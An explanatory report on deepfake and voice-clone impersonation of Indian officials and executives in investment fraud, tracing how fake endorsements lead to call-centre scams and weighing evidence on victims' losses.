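# AI-generated impersonation in investment fraud and how to counter it

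## What counts as AI-generated impersonation in investment fraud?

AI-generated impersonation in investment fraud is the use of synthetic video, images or audio of a real person to persuade others to pay for a fake investment. The person is usually someone people trust on financial matters, such as the head of a stock exchange, a finance minister or a well-known business leader. In January 2026, a video spread on Indian social media in which Sundararaman Ramamurthy, chief executive of BSE (formerly the Bombay Stock Exchange), appeared to recommend shares. According to Rediff's *BSE cautions investors against deepfake video of its CEO* (2026), the clip included the line "you will have Rs 8 million by 2027" and urged viewers to join a WhatsApp channel. Ramamurthy had given no such advice.

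It is easy to show that fakes like this circulate, but harder to show that one caused a particular loss, because the victim may also have dealt with a bogus adviser, a chat group and a counterfeit trading app before paying. Even if fakes did cause losses, they may not have raised the total that fraudsters take, since some of those victims might have fallen for an older trick instead. Public discussion often conflates these three claims. Ramamurthy was more careful in the BBC's *Deepfake attack*, admitting that BSE did not know how many people had seen the video and could not judge whether it had a big impact.

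### Deepfakes, voice clones and cheapfakes

A deepfake is video, an image or audio that someone has generated or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. The Ramamurthy video is an example. A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. It can be the soundtrack of a deepfake video or be used on its own in a phone call or voice message. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), criminals used a clone of a chief executive's voice to take $243,000 from a British energy company in 2019.

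A cheapfake is a misleading clip made by ordinary editing, such as recutting or dubbing, without AI generation. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* cites a 2020 video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that someone slowed down to make her look drunk. The term comes from *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, where Paris and Donovan argue that successful deception has never required advanced technology. They also count lookalikes and relabelled footage as cheapfakes.

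*How Do Deepfakes Do Harm?* (2019) compares the two main ways software can falsify a filmed face. A face swap keeps the movements of a real video and puts a different face on them. Facial re-enactment keeps the face and changes its movements, sometimes to match a soundtrack. Re-enactment is better suited to fake endorsements. A program that has learned from a large amount of footage which mouth shapes go with which sounds can redraw a speaker's lips to match new words, while the office, the suit and the broadcaster's logo stay unchanged. Voice cloning rests on a similar idea. A model trained on many people's speech extracts the distinctive pitch, accent and pacing of one person's voice from recordings, and can then produce sentences that person never spoke.

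Neither method needs the person's cooperation, only recordings. Exchange chiefs and ministers give many long interviews and conference speeches, facing the camera, with clean sound, and the footage stays online. In a 2024 Hong Kong case, a police officer told reporters that scammers had copied their targets' voices using video and audio found on YouTube, according to *Deepfake scam video cost company $26M*. Real footage of public figures in finance also shows them talking about markets, which gives the fraudster a plausible setting.

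### Investment fraud and the Indian setting

Investment fraud means taking money by deceit for an investment that does not exist or is not what the seller promised. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the country's securities markets, has warned of both kinds. SEBI's *Caution to Investors on Stock Market Scams through Account Handling Services* (2026) describes self-styled experts who falsely promise risk-free profits, trade real shares through the customer's own account, and claim part of any gain but bear none of the loss. In August 2025, SEBI warned of an investment that did not exist. Apps and chat groups were offering Indian residents access to the market through foreign institutional accounts, a route the law closes to residents with limited exceptions.

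Impersonation in investment fraud is much older than deepfakes. In the *Joint Press Release on Caution to Investors* (2024), published by the exchange MSEI, India's exchanges warned investors about people who showed fake certificates from SEBI, India's securities regulator, and offered apps that mimicked those of real brokers. Fraudsters have also used forged SEBI letterhead to demand unpaid transaction tax. That scheme involves no AI, and the victim thinks they are paying a tax bill rather than investing.

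The potential audience for all this has grown. NDTV reported in April 2024, with share prices at record highs, that buying by individuals had risen sharply in recent years and that regulators were worried about influencers on social media. A newcomer to the market meets several public bodies and large institutions with different jobs:

- SEBI writes the rules for the securities markets and registers the brokers, advisers and funds that may deal with investors. Anyone can look up a firm's registration on its website.
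- The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) opened for trading in 1994. It runs the market itself and, as NSE (2026) describes its role, also oversees whether brokers and listed companies follow SEBI's rules and its own.
- BSE is the other main exchange. It also takes up investors' complaints against listed companies: it received 173 in September 2025, according to IANS's *BSE warns investors against fake social media accounts using its officials’ photos* (2025).
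- The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, supervises the banks and payment systems through which stolen money has to move.
- The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), part of the Home Ministry, collects cybercrime complaints. Victims can report by telephone on 1930 or through a national website.

NSE's service conditions forbid its employees to recommend shares, The Tribune reported in 2024, and BSE says none of its officials recommend shares in any capacity or run WhatsApp or Telegram groups. An exchange polices the companies whose shares trade on it, and its staff may learn things about them before the public does, so a share tip from its chief would be a conflict of interest at best. A video of an exchange chief recommending a share is therefore false whether or not AI made it, and a viewer who knows the rule doesn't need to check the lip movements. Clips of ministers are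 harder to judge this way, because ministers do promote genuine government savings schemes.

Both exchanges have had to repeat the point in several warnings, including NSE's *Caution for Investors* (2024), which is about fake videos of NSE's chief executive, Ashishkumar Chauhan. Rupee sums in such cases are usually given in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). At the exchange rate implied by NSE's April 2026 valuation of the Indian share market, a crore is worth about $106,000.

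### Three uses of a fake executive

The Ramamurthy clip is a broadcast endorsement. Its makers show it to as many people as possible and wait for some to respond, join a chat group and eventually pay. The victims are small investors whose only connection with the person on screen is recognising the face.

Fraudsters also use the same technology to target individual employees inside companies. In July 2026, SEBI passed on an alert from I4C about the "Boss Scam" (*Caution to Regulated entities and listed companies*, 2026). Fraudsters pose as a firm's chief executive or managing director and tell a finance officer to send money to a mule account, a bank account used to move stolen money and often held in someone else's name. They may add that the deal is price-sensitive and must stay secret. I4C had seen two versions. In one, the fraudsters use a cloned voice, an AI-altered video call or a fake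 chat group. In the other, the officer opens an infected file, and the fraudsters take over the officer's WhatsApp account or secretly save their own number under the boss's name. The second version needs no synthetic media, so a count of Boss Scams would overstate the number of deepfakes.

The best-known case of this kind involved Arup, a British engineering firm, in January 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, joined a group video meeting about a confidential transaction, and then sent HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, in 15 transfers, according to Fortune (2024). Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* reported that Arup has confirmed the fraudsters used fake voices and images. The police concluded that the meeting was a recording made from public clips and that nobody in it responded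 to the employee, although accounts of the case often suggest that the employee talked with live deepfakes. The Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written answer to legislators in June 2024, gives the police's conclusions, including that the fraudsters soon ended the meeting on a pretext and gave the remaining instructions by text message.

Figures from the same answer show why it matters to distinguish fake orders to employees from fake endorsements. Two fake video meetings, one at Arup and one at a trading company in May 2024, cost the companies about HK$204 million in total. In the seven months to the end of May 2024, police also recorded 21 deepfake clips of officials or celebrities online, but had no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result. The clips may still have caused losses, because a small investor who pays weeks after seeing a video may never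 mention it to the police, whereas a company's accounts show what was paid and on whose instruction. A headline total for "deepfake fraud" in Hong Kong that year would have consisted almost entirely of corporate transfers, and a reader would have learned almost nothing from it about fake endorsements.

Fraudsters can also use a fake announcement to move a share price. They show a chief executive admitting to a disaster or claiming a triumph, and profit by trading the company's real shares before the truth comes out. The Carnegie Endowment expected clever criminals to pick an executive already in a corporate crisis, who might lack the credibility to rebut the fake. The victims lose money by buying or selling at the wrong price, rather than by paying the fraudster directly.

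Fake endorsements can also become market manipulation. DT Next's *BSE warns investors against 4th fake deepfake video of CEO Ramamurthy* describes a spring 2026 warning from BSE about a clip that pushed viewers towards selected stocks for quick gains, as well as towards private groups. If the people behind the clip already held those stocks, they stood to profit from the buying alone. A scheme is market manipulation when victims buy real shares on a real exchange at a price the fake has pushed up, whereas fake endorsements usually lead to investment fraud in which victims pay into the fraudster's own account.

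### Hard cases

**A real interview with a new voice.** Several fakes of Nirmala Sitharaman, India's finance minister, start from genuine footage. The Quint traced one, which promoted an investment app, to an interview on the news channel CNN-News18, and BOOM, another fact-checking outlet, traced a second to a public event in Andhra Pradesh. In a third, which the AI Incident Database's *Purported AI-Manipulated Video of Nirmala Sitharaman Reportedly Promoted High-Return Investment Scam* (2026) records, someone had laid synthetic audio and added text over webinar footage. The advertisement offered up to ₹25 lakh a month on a deposit of ₹22,000, more than a hundred times the stake every month. (The database's editors found no evidence either way on whether anyone paid.)

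These are deepfakes even if every frame is authentic, because the synthetic voice makes a real person appear to say something they did not. When The Quint ran another Sitharaman clip through a detection tool, the result was 99 percent confidence that the audio was AI-generated and 67 percent for the visuals. If a human mimic had recorded the new soundtrack, the result would have been a cheapfake. An honest AI translation of the minister's own words is neither a deepfake nor a cheapfake. India's rules on synthetic media, amended in February 2026, make a similar distinction. They cover voice cloning, according to the law firm Freshfields, and exempt changes made solely for purposes such as translation or accessibility, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

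**A presenter who resembles nobody.** A fraudster who uses AI to generate a "market analyst" who does not exist is committing investment fraud, but not impersonation. The invented analyst borrows no one's reputation, no exchange can issue a denial, and no real person can complain that the likeness is theirs. European law may well treat the result as a deepfake anyway. The EU's AI Act refers to content resembling "existing persons", but in guidelines of July 2026 the European Commission (2026) reads this to include anyone who "can plausibly exist", and names realistic AI personas among its examples. That reading makes sense for a labelling rule, where the worry is that viewers take synthetic footage for real, but it is too wide for impersonation. A count that follows the European definition will include cases that a count of impersonations should leave out.

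A scam page might show an unaltered video of a minister praising India's growth under a headline announcing the minister's secret trading platform. This fits Paris and Donovan's category of re-contextualised footage. It is a cheapfake because the deception comes from pairing a real video with a false headline, which takes no AI. If the clip uses a cloned voice, it is a deepfake.

**A police report that mentions only a "fake video"** could describe any of the above except the honest translation. Unless an investigator, a detection tool or the discovery of the original footage settles the method, the fair entry is "fake video, method unknown". That uncertainty tends to disappear as reports are retold. In April 2024 NSE stated that clips of Chauhan had been "falsely created using technology" and that they "seem" to have involved sophisticated tools for imitating voice and expression, the Deccan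 Herald reported. *NSE Alerts Against Deepfake Investment Scams* (2024), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes the videos as "created using advanced AI technology", with no "seem". NSE's description does make AI likely. But the entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated, so anyone who counts such entries is relying on an AI paraphrase of a news report about what NSE suspected.

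## How does a fake endorsement turn into a stolen payment?

A fake endorsement usually draws people into a sales operation. The video or article brings them to a form or a chat group, and other people then spend weeks or months asking them for money. In June 2026, the cybercrime branch of the Rajasthan police described how the scam works in India. According to IANS's *AI Deepfakes & Fake Investment Apps* (2026), it starts with a social media advertisement that carries a deepfake of an investor, industrialist or celebrity. The viewer ends up in a WhatsApp or Telegram group and installs a trading app that displays profits. Anyone who tries to withdraw them is told to pay taxes and commissions first.

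Police mostly see this fraud from the victim's side. The best view of the scammers' side comes from "Scam Empire", an investigation that the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), Swedish Television and 30 other media partners published in March 2025. It draws on leaked files, including more than 20,000 hours of recorded calls, from two groups of call centres, one in Georgia and one with offices in Israel and several European countries. European Press Prize's *Scam empire* reprints the main story, which follows Annika Gustafson, a retired Swedish journalist who lost all her savings within five months of answering a Facebook advertisement. Most customers of the larger group lived in Canada, Spain, Australia, Britain and South Africa, so the leak shows how such a business works but not who is behind the Indian cases.

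### The advertisement

The scripts are similar. A government employee in Hyderabad lost ₹3.2 lakh after watching a deepfake in which Nirmala Sitharaman, the finance minister, appeared to offer lakhs of rupees a month for a single payment of ₹21,000, according to Hyderabad News Hunt's *Cyber crooks use AI deepfake of Nirmala Sitharaman to dupe man*. In another AI-generated clip, the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appears to call a government-backed investment app corrupt, and Sitharaman appears to reply in Parliament that the app is official and open to everyone (Onmanorama, 2026).

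British and Canadian versions also invent a dispute with the authorities. *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans* (Stocks, Mannering and colleagues, 2025) describes a fake article in which the Bank of England was suing the television presenter Ben Fogle for revealing the secret of easy money. In another, a "Canadian Security Commission" had shut down a talk show. The dispute explains why viewers have never heard of the scheme, and may also give them a reason to distrust any official who later warns them about it.

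AI can supply the face and voice in these advertisements, but many don't use it. The one that deceived Gustafson looked like a newspaper story about a famous television host who earned money while sleeping. She suspected a hoax until she saw that a journalist at the daily Aftonbladet had apparently checked it. Stocks and colleagues found that the promotions behind the call centres often took this form. Their evidence for deepfake video is weaker. A British victim they call Mark, who lost at least £25,000, remembered it all starting with a video of Fogle trading, but Fogle's legal team never found the footage. Australia's competition regulator described a clearer case, in which a man lost $80,000 in cryptocurrency after seeing a deepfake interview with Elon Musk.

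Some deepfakes of ministers promote something other than an investment. In October 2026 I4C, the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre, warned of a rise in Facebook and Instagram advertisements that used deepfakes of the prime minister, the finance minister and state chief ministers to promote fake welfare schemes (Deccan Chronicle, *Deepfake Ads of PM, CMS Used To Dupe Public*, 2026).

The clip or article links to an ordinary landing page with a form that collects a name and a phone number.

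### The phone call and the chat group

People who fill in the form get a call. In the Hyderabad case, a supposed investment agent rang within days. The call centres in the leak rang within a day, and often within minutes during business hours, according to *The Milking*, an analysis by Qurium, a digital-security organisation that worked on the files. The caller was a person following a script, which included telling victims how young they sounded. Their job was to collect identity documents and a first deposit of $250.

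The caller often represented a platform with a different name from the advertised one, which confused people. But the endorsement could still matter at this point. One agent wrote of a 63-year-old Canadian customer, "very serious man, was impressed with Elon Musk platform", and added that the man would invest more if it worked.

In the chat-group version, the newcomer joins what looks like a group of satisfied investors. The Rajasthan police say that most members of groups with names like "Elite Investment Group" are fake accounts or bots, and that the fraudsters fill the chat with invented testimonials and screenshots of profits. This doesn't require AI, since one person can run many accounts and a simple script can post prepared messages on a schedule. A language model could vary the messages and answer newcomers at any hour, but the police did not say whether the fraudsters use one.

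### A balance that the fraudster controls

First payments are small. Coastaldigest.com's *How Mangaluru man lost ₹22 lakh after believing fake video* (2025) reports that a man in Mangaluru, on India's south-west coast, first paid ₹12,600 (about $130) after seeing a fake Sitharaman video on Facebook in October 2024. The money goes to the fraudsters, and the app or website shows whatever balance they choose. Displaying a false balance requires no AI.

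Gustafson's first balance showed a profit of $19. Her "financial adviser", who called himself Anthony Adams and worked from an office in Tbilisi, then persuaded her to install AnyDesk, a legitimate program that lets one person see and control another's computer. With it he could watch her screen while he told her where to click. In January 2024 he sold her a "risk free" deal in Tesla shares for $2,500. Three days later her account showed $6,288, although Tesla's share price was falling that month. He had bought no shares. He next proposed a larger "investment" in Bitcoin. She could not afford it, so he helped her apply for loans until a lender agreed to lend her about €9,000.

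This took a lot of human work. Qurium found that agents kept track of their customers' families and hobbies, and that many victims stayed in contact with an agent for six months or more. New agents had a "whisperer", a senior colleague who listened in and told them what to say.

Some schemes also pay a little money back. In September 2025 the Kerala police warned about fake versions of a trading platform called Capitalix. The fraudsters allowed small withdrawals at first, then blocked the accounts and demanded more money, according to The South First's *Kerala police caution against online investment fraud being run under ‘CAPITALIX’* (2025). A cautious investor would probably try a withdrawal before committing more, and a successful one looks like proof that the platform is genuine. These payouts cost the fraudsters little, since victims in the leaked records got back about 2 percent of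 what they had paid in.

The same warning mentions both AI-generated videos of business leaders and the case of a pharmaceutical company owner who lost ₹24.76 crore, about $2.6 million, between March 2023 and August 2025. The police account of the owner's case includes a contact called "Daniel" and a fake website but no video, so it is not evidence of a deepfake loss.

### Fees, threats and "recovery"

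The balance stops growing when the victim asks to withdraw the money. An 81-year-old retired employee, who had first seen a fake Sitharaman video, discovered the fraud when the supposed platform asked for a ₹20 lakh withdrawal fee, according to Outlook Money's *Crypto Scam Costs Retired Employee Over Rs 1 Crore*. By then he had lost about ₹1.60 crore. In the Mangaluru case, the callers demanded further payments for reasons that included taxes, currency adjustments and a penalty for entering a bank branch code incorrectly. When the man hesitated, they threatened him with a money-laundering case. By March 2025 he had dealt with five named contacts and paid ₹22.59 lakh.

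Gustafson asked to withdraw the €74,000 she believed she had made. She received an official-looking notice that the transaction had been flagged for possible money laundering and that another large payment would release it. She told Adams she was considering suicide. He told her to stay calm and borrow from relatives, friends or neighbours.

Some victims then get a fake offer to recover their money. The Georgian group had a "recovery department", whose staff posed as the Financial Action Task Force (a real intergovernmental body against money laundering), a British regulator, or lawyers who wanted 10 percent in advance. The Irish Times' *I'll have to tell my husband I've lost all our money* (2025) reports that an Irish diplomat got such an offer from a man calling from the same Tbilisi office as the people who had taken the diplomat's money. The diplomat hung up. Qurium found that the department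 did not do very well, because its targets had little money left and knew more about fraud by then.

People in the call centres again do most of the work, with forged documents to back them up. The only use of AI there that Qurium mentions is for the faces on some of the fake passports that agents sent to doubtful customers. But the leaked records end in February 2025, and voice software that can hold a sales conversation has improved a great deal since, so the call centres may already be using more AI.

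### Thirty transfers in Kozhikode

In November 2026, police in Kozhikode, a district in Kerala, registered a complaint from a 63-year-old man who had lost ₹1.41 crore (about $150,000). *Keralam senior citizen loses Rs 1.41 cr in fake online trading scheme* (Senjo, 2026) gives the police account. The man came across a fake video of Sitharaman on Facebook that promised attractive returns from online trading. He believed it, clicked the link beside it and followed the instructions he received. Between 6 June 2025 and 4 November 2026, he made 30 transfers from his two bank accounts to various other accounts. He received no profits and did not get his capital back.

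The video explains why he clicked, and may well explain the first payment. But he made 30 transfers over 17 months, about one every two and a half weeks, averaging ₹4.7 lakh each, and a clip he saw at the start is a poor explanation for the later ones. Somebody gave him instructions throughout, but the published accounts do not identify who, or explain whether a rising balance, a friendly adviser or a series of fees kept him paying.

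His wealth also affected how much he could lose. Madhyamam's *സൈബർ തട്ടിപ്പ്; മുൻ പ്രവാസി ബിസിനസുകാരന് നഷ്ടമായത് 1.4 കോടി* (2026) describes him as a former expatriate businessman, and a poorer man who believed the same video could have lost far less. Manorama News (2026) reports that an elderly couple in Vadakara, in the same district, lost ₹3 lakh after watching an AI-generated video of Sitharaman, and that bank officials stepped in before they lost more.

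Even a scheme that begins with a plain link can draw repeated payments. A 55-year-old man in Panvel, near Mumbai, clicked on an internet link about stock trading, which took him to a Telegram group and then to a fake app. He sent ₹21.96 lakh in about 30 transactions between 15 January and 26 March 2024, according to *Man loses ₹22 lakh to scammers in stock trading fraud* (Sharma, 2024).

The Kozhikode video may still have been a cause of the whole loss, since the man might never have entered the scheme without it. His belief that the finance minister backed the platform may also have helped him overcome later doubts. But the video alone doesn't explain the size of the loss, and a headline that links ₹1.41 crore to a fake video can lead readers to think it does.

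It is also uncertain whether AI made the video. The police called it a "fake video", and the word "deepfake" appears only in the summary that the news site Rediff put above the agency report. The reports do not establish whether someone cloned the minister's voice, altered her lips or re-edited old footage, or whether the clip was a paid advertisement. Several fake Sitharaman clips from the same period had AI-generated voices, so a deepfake is the most likely explanation, but the method is still unknown.

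### The businesses behind the callers

The call centres in the leak left most of their advertising to affiliate marketers, firms that run advertisements for other companies and earn a commission on the customers they bring in. The call centres then bought names and phone numbers from these firms. Qurium (2025) found that affiliates ran the fake celebrity advertisements, often using imitations of well-known newspapers. Gustafson's details came from a firm called Oray Ads. According to the OCCRP story, reporters found no evidence that such firms knew their clients were fraudsters, but Qurium holds that the affiliates were fully aware of it. The affiliates should at least have wondered, because their fees were very high for the industry and many of the platforms had no licence.

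The call centres paid roughly $1,000 for each person who made a first deposit, which was usually $250, so they lost about $750 on any victim who paid nothing more. The larger group, which had 480 employees in August 2023, took $240 million from about 26,000 people in four years. That is roughly $9,000 each, so the agents took nearly all of the money after the first deposit. At least 10 percent of the money went on marketing, which gives the affiliates a strong reason to use any face or format that brings in more victims.

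*These 81 Investment Platforms Were Part of a Scam Network* (Farran and Lozovsky, 2025) traces 81 trading platform brands, 49 of which claimed an address in Switzerland, to the larger group. After a regulator warned about a brand, its deposits typically fell to almost nothing within months, and a new brand replaced it. The same agents worked for all the brands, using the same spreadsheets.

These scams predate generative AI. An earlier OCCRP investigation, *Trail of Broken Lives Leads to Kyiv Call Center*, describes Milton Group, a Ukrainian firm whose staff sold fake investments across the world under armed guard. The reporters called it "an old-fashioned boiler-room scam", a reference to the rooms of high-pressure telephone salesmen who sold worthless shares long before social media.

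The Georgian agents applied for their jobs and earned bonuses. But in parts of Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, criminal groups run online fraud from guarded compounds, and many of the workers are trafficking victims who cannot leave. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that such groups might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia. Forced labour makes long conversations with fraud victims very cheap, which is one reason these operations could grow so large before software could hold such conversations.

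The Kozhikode reports do not link the callers to either kind of operation. Phone numbers are little help. The Mangaluru complaint mentions foreign numbers, but when a Swedish television presenter traced a caller who claimed to be in London, the caller was in Estonia.

### Where a better fake makes a difference

A fake endorsement can increase the number of victims by persuading more viewers to join a scam's chat group. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people see an advertisement for a fake trading scheme, 0.1 percent of them join the chat group, and 2 percent of those who join eventually pay. That makes 1,000 members and 20 victims. If a convincing deepfake of a minister raises the joining rate to 0.15 percent and changes nothing else, there are 1,500 members and 30 victims.

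The second assumption may overstate the effect of the fake endorsement, because the extra 500 people might be less committed than the rest. The table also covers that possibility and a scheme with a plain advertisement and more persuasive callers.

| Invented scenario (a million views each) | Join the group | Share who pay | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advertisement | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Convincing fake | 1,500 | 2% | 30 |
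| Convincing fake, but the extra 500 pay at half the rate | 1,500 | 1.67% | 25 |
| Plain advertisement, better callers | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |

Here, better callers increase the number of victims as much as a better fake does. They can also raise the amount each victim pays, which the table leaves out. If the average loss were ₹5 lakh, the 20 victims in the first row would lose ₹1 crore in total, which is less than the man in Kozhikode lost alone.

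In the leak, about 7 percent of the people who registered with the call centres' platforms made a first deposit, well above the invented 2 percent. The two rates are not quite comparable, because someone who leaves a phone number on an investment site has already shown more interest than someone who joins a chat group.

A fake could also change things that the calculation holds fixed. If people share the clip, or if AI lets one fraudster produce it cheaply in a dozen Indian languages, the number of views will rise too. If the minister's apparent endorsement still persuades people after the first phone call, as Musk's did for the Canadian customer, a larger share may pay. However, the ten extra victims add to the national total only if they would not otherwise have paid another fraudster that year.

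Affiliates who earn about $1,000 per depositor have a strong incentive to measure how many more depositors a deepfake brings in. Their tracking software already counts the depositors each affiliate supplies. If investigators could match those counts to the advertisements that brought the depositors in, with and without a deepfake, they would have the two joining rates that had to be invented here.

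## Which officials and executives have been impersonated in India, and what have victims lost?

In India, fraudsters have faked endorsements by the heads of both main stock exchanges, the central bank governor, the prime minister, the finance minister and several famous business leaders. The exchanges and the central bank have warned repeatedly about fakes of their own chiefs, almost always without mentioning a victim. People who reported losses to the police had seen fakes of better-known people, most often the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, who was impersonated in the video that drew in the Kozhikode man.

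### The exchange chiefs and the central bank governor

Public denials go back to at least December 2023, when the industrialist Ratan Tata used an Instagram post to label as "fake" a video in which he appeared to urge viewers to make "risk-free" investments. In April 2024 the stock exchange NSE warned about fake clips of its chief executive, Ashishkumar Chauhan. Another exchange, BSE, followed around 18 April with a warning about its own chief executive, Sundararaman Ramamurthy.

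Ramamurthy said a few weeks later, in the Financial Times' *Deepfake ‘menace’ hurting retail investors, warns head of India’s BSE bourse*, that he had learned about the video from a friend. The clips told people to join investment communities. Fraudsters also sent BSE staff WhatsApp messages in his name to try to get money from them. He filed a police complaint, but BSE officials admitted that they had limited means to fight back, since many of the scams came from internet addresses outside India.

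Ramamurthy also said he had not seen "any economic dent" from the scams. Deepfakes could still be hurting small investors, as the headline claimed, because a loss that ruins a household is far too small to show up in an exchange's figures.

On 10 June 2024 NSE warned again about fake audio and video clips of Chauhan, which used his face and voice and NSE's logo to give investment advice. It was asking platforms to remove them "wherever possible" and reported no victims. NSE's file of press coverage of this warning includes more than a dozen news outlets, many of which printed the same agency text almost word for word. Counting headlines would therefore overstate the number of fakes, because the coverage was of one press release about "a few" clips.

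On 19 November 2024, the Reserve Bank of India warned of social media videos in which its governor appeared to launch or support investment schemes (*RBI cautions public on deepfake videos of Top Management*, 2024). The bank called the videos deepfakes and did not mention any victims.

The fact-checking site Factly examined a similar clip of Sitharaman with Shaktikanta Das, then governor. Their lips and voices did not match, and two detection tools, TrueMedia and Hive, indicated altered faces and cloned voices. A link below the video led to a counterfeit copy of the India Today news site that collected visitors' data. Factly's findings are much better evidence of AI use than any of the exchanges' warnings, but they do not involve a victim.

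### Four incidents, perhaps one video

Ramamurthy was impersonated again in 2026. On 12 January, BSE warned about the clip that promised viewers ₹8 million by 2027, which was spreading on messaging platforms and social media, according to IANS's *BSE warns investors about fake deepfake video misusing CEO’s identity*. Ramamurthy told the BBC that BSE files a complaint whenever this happens and asks Instagram and other platforms to remove the video.

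On 8 March BSE issued another warning, about a video that it said had "resurfaced multiple times" despite attempts to remove it (Lokmat Times, *BSE cautions investors against resurfaced deepfake video misusing MD & CEO's identity*, 2026). According to DT Next, BSE reported "the fourth such incident in the past four months" on 24 April.

DT Next's headline reported a fourth incident as a fourth video, as did the AI-written summary in *BSE Warns of Repeated Deepfake Scams Targeting Investors*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. But the April warning was also about a video "resurfacing", so fraudsters may have posted the same clip again and again. The descriptions differ slightly, as the January clip promoted a WhatsApp channel, while the April one pushed selected stocks as well as private WhatsApp and Telegram groups. That could mean new footage or just a fuller press release.

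The OECD's monitor can also record a deepfake as harmful without evidence that anyone lost money. It separates "incidents", in which AI has caused harm, from "hazards", in which it plausibly could. The OECD's *Bombay Stock Exchange Warns of Fraudulent Deepfake Video Scam* classes the resurfaced clip as an incident because the video was circulating. The OECD's *BSE Warns Investors About AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Impersonating CEO* (2024) collects 16 news reports of BSE's first warning. The monitor's software labelled 13 of them as incidents and three as hazards, although all 16 covered the same statement and none identified anyone who had lost money.

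Both exchanges also warn about frauds that don't require AI. In October 2025 BSE warned of fake social media accounts that used its officials' photographs, IANS reported. In April 2026 NSE warned about a tipster who promised guaranteed returns and offered illegal off-exchange trading under the name "Crude Call", which had a website, an app and a Facebook page.

### Ministers, and the warnings since April 2026

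Later official warnings mostly concern impersonations of other people or other methods of fraud. In July 2026 SEBI warned companies about the "Boss Scam", in which fraudsters also contacted staff through Microsoft Teams, according to Prokerala's *SEBI warns firms against 'Boss Scam' cyber fraud targeting CEOs* (2026). In October it warned about invitation-only WhatsApp groups that offer share tips. These groups use overseas phone numbers and invented testimonials about profits, according to Business Standard's *Sebi warns investors against fraudulent WhatsApp stock tip groups* (2026).

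Deccan Chronicle reported that victims of the fake welfare schemes that I4C warned about in the same month lost money through UPI, India's instant payment system. Those losses should not be counted as investment fraud.

Fakes impersonating Sitharaman promote investments, including one that promised ₹2.5 lakh a month for an initial ₹22,000. On 31 July 2026, the government's fact-checking unit, PIB Fact Check, called it "fake and AI-generated", according to Hindustan Times' *Did Nirmala Sitharaman promote a scheme promising ₹2.5 lakh monthly?* (2026).

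The entry price is nearly the same across the fakes of her, even when the promised income differs. It was ₹21,000 in the clip that deceived the government employee in Hyderabad, and ₹22,000 in the altered webinar that promised up to ₹25 lakh a month. Those sums are worth about $220 to $235 at the 2026 exchange rate, but were closer to $250 in 2024 and 2025, when the rupee was stronger. The call centres in the "Scam Empire" leak usually asked for a first deposit of $250. The Indian advertisements may therefore lead to the same kind of dollar-priced trading platform, although fraudsters also copy each other's scripts.

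### The people who lost money

Press reports and incident databases describe at least 13 cases in which someone in India lost money after seeing a fake of a famous person, counting a couple as one case. The previous section described five of these cases, all involving fakes of Sitharaman: those of the Hyderabad employee, the man in Mangaluru, the 81-year-old retired employee, the Kozhikode man and the couple in Vadakara. The table lists the other eight.

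| Victim and date of report | Person shown | Where the fake appeared or led | Loss | How reports describe the fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman and retired man, Bengaluru, November 2024 | Narayana Murthy, Mukesh Ambani | Fake trading websites | ₹80–95 lakh together | "Deepfake" |
| Woman, 79, Bengaluru, 2025 | Narayana Murthy | Website of a fake British firm | ₹35 lakh | "Purported" deepfake |
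| Woman, 57, Bengaluru, September 2025 | Sadhguru | Fake trading platform | ₹3.75 crore | "Deepfake", in an AI-written summary |
| Doctor, 76, Hyderabad, July 2026 | Sitharaman | Social media advertisement | ₹86.44 lakh | "Fake advertisement" |
| Woman, 38, Pune, August 2026 | Ratan Tata | Instagram | ₹4.09 lakh | "Fake video"; "deepfake" in the headline |
| Businessman, Bengaluru, September 2026 | Narendra Modi | Facebook | ₹7.66 lakh | "Fake video"; tagged "deepfake" |
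| Woman, 45, Kozhikode district, November 2026 | Sitharaman | Facebook | ₹49.2 lakh | "Fake video" |

The two Bengaluru victims from November 2024 had seen deepfake videos of Narayana Murthy, co-founder of the software company Infosys, and Mukesh Ambani, who chairs the conglomerate Reliance. Reports differ on their combined loss. The Tribune's *How fake videos of Narayana Murthy, Mukesh Ambani lure investors* gives ₹95 lakh, while Choudhury (2024), in *Two fall prey to Narayana Murthy and Mukesh Ambani's deepfake videos*, gives nearly ₹80 lakh, citing The Times of India.

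CosmicTaco's *Bengaluru Residents Lose ₹ 80 Lakh to Deepfake Scams*, a forum post that condenses press reports, lists losses of ₹67.1 lakh for the woman and ₹19 lakh for the retired man, a total of ₹86.1 lakh. The woman invested in several schemes and received small returns at first, the same tactic that the Kerala police described in the Capitalix case.

The 79-year-old had also seen a video of Murthy. Fraudsters pressed her for larger and larger payments over eight months, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1240*, whose editors call the deepfake "purported". The entry is based on The Times of India's *AI scam uses Narayana Murthy deepfake, dupes 79-year-old Bengaluru woman* (2025), which calls it a deepfake without qualification in its headline. The article also reports that police were looking into possible extortion. As in Kozhikode, a video at the start can explain only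 part of why the victim kept paying for eight months.

The largest loss by far involved a deepfake of the spiritual leader Sadhguru, rather than of an official or executive. A 57-year-old woman lost ₹3.75 crore, about $400,000, after seeing him appear to endorse a trading platform, according to the OECD's *Bengaluru Woman Defrauded of Rs 3.75 Crore by AI-Generated Deepfake Video* (2025). The OECD summary is AI-written, and it attributes the loss directly to the deepfake although the police were still investigating.

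Losses can take more than a year to become public. In the Pune case, the woman told police that she saw the Tata video on Instagram between 9 October 2024 and 13 June 2025, but the story did not appear until August 2026, in Webindia123's *Pune*. She clicked on a link, installed an app and then heard from a man on Microsoft Teams, who won her trust and told her which accounts to pay. Tata died on 9 October 2024, so he could not disown this video as he had the one in 2023. The police account refers to a "fake video", and "deepfake" appears only in the headline.

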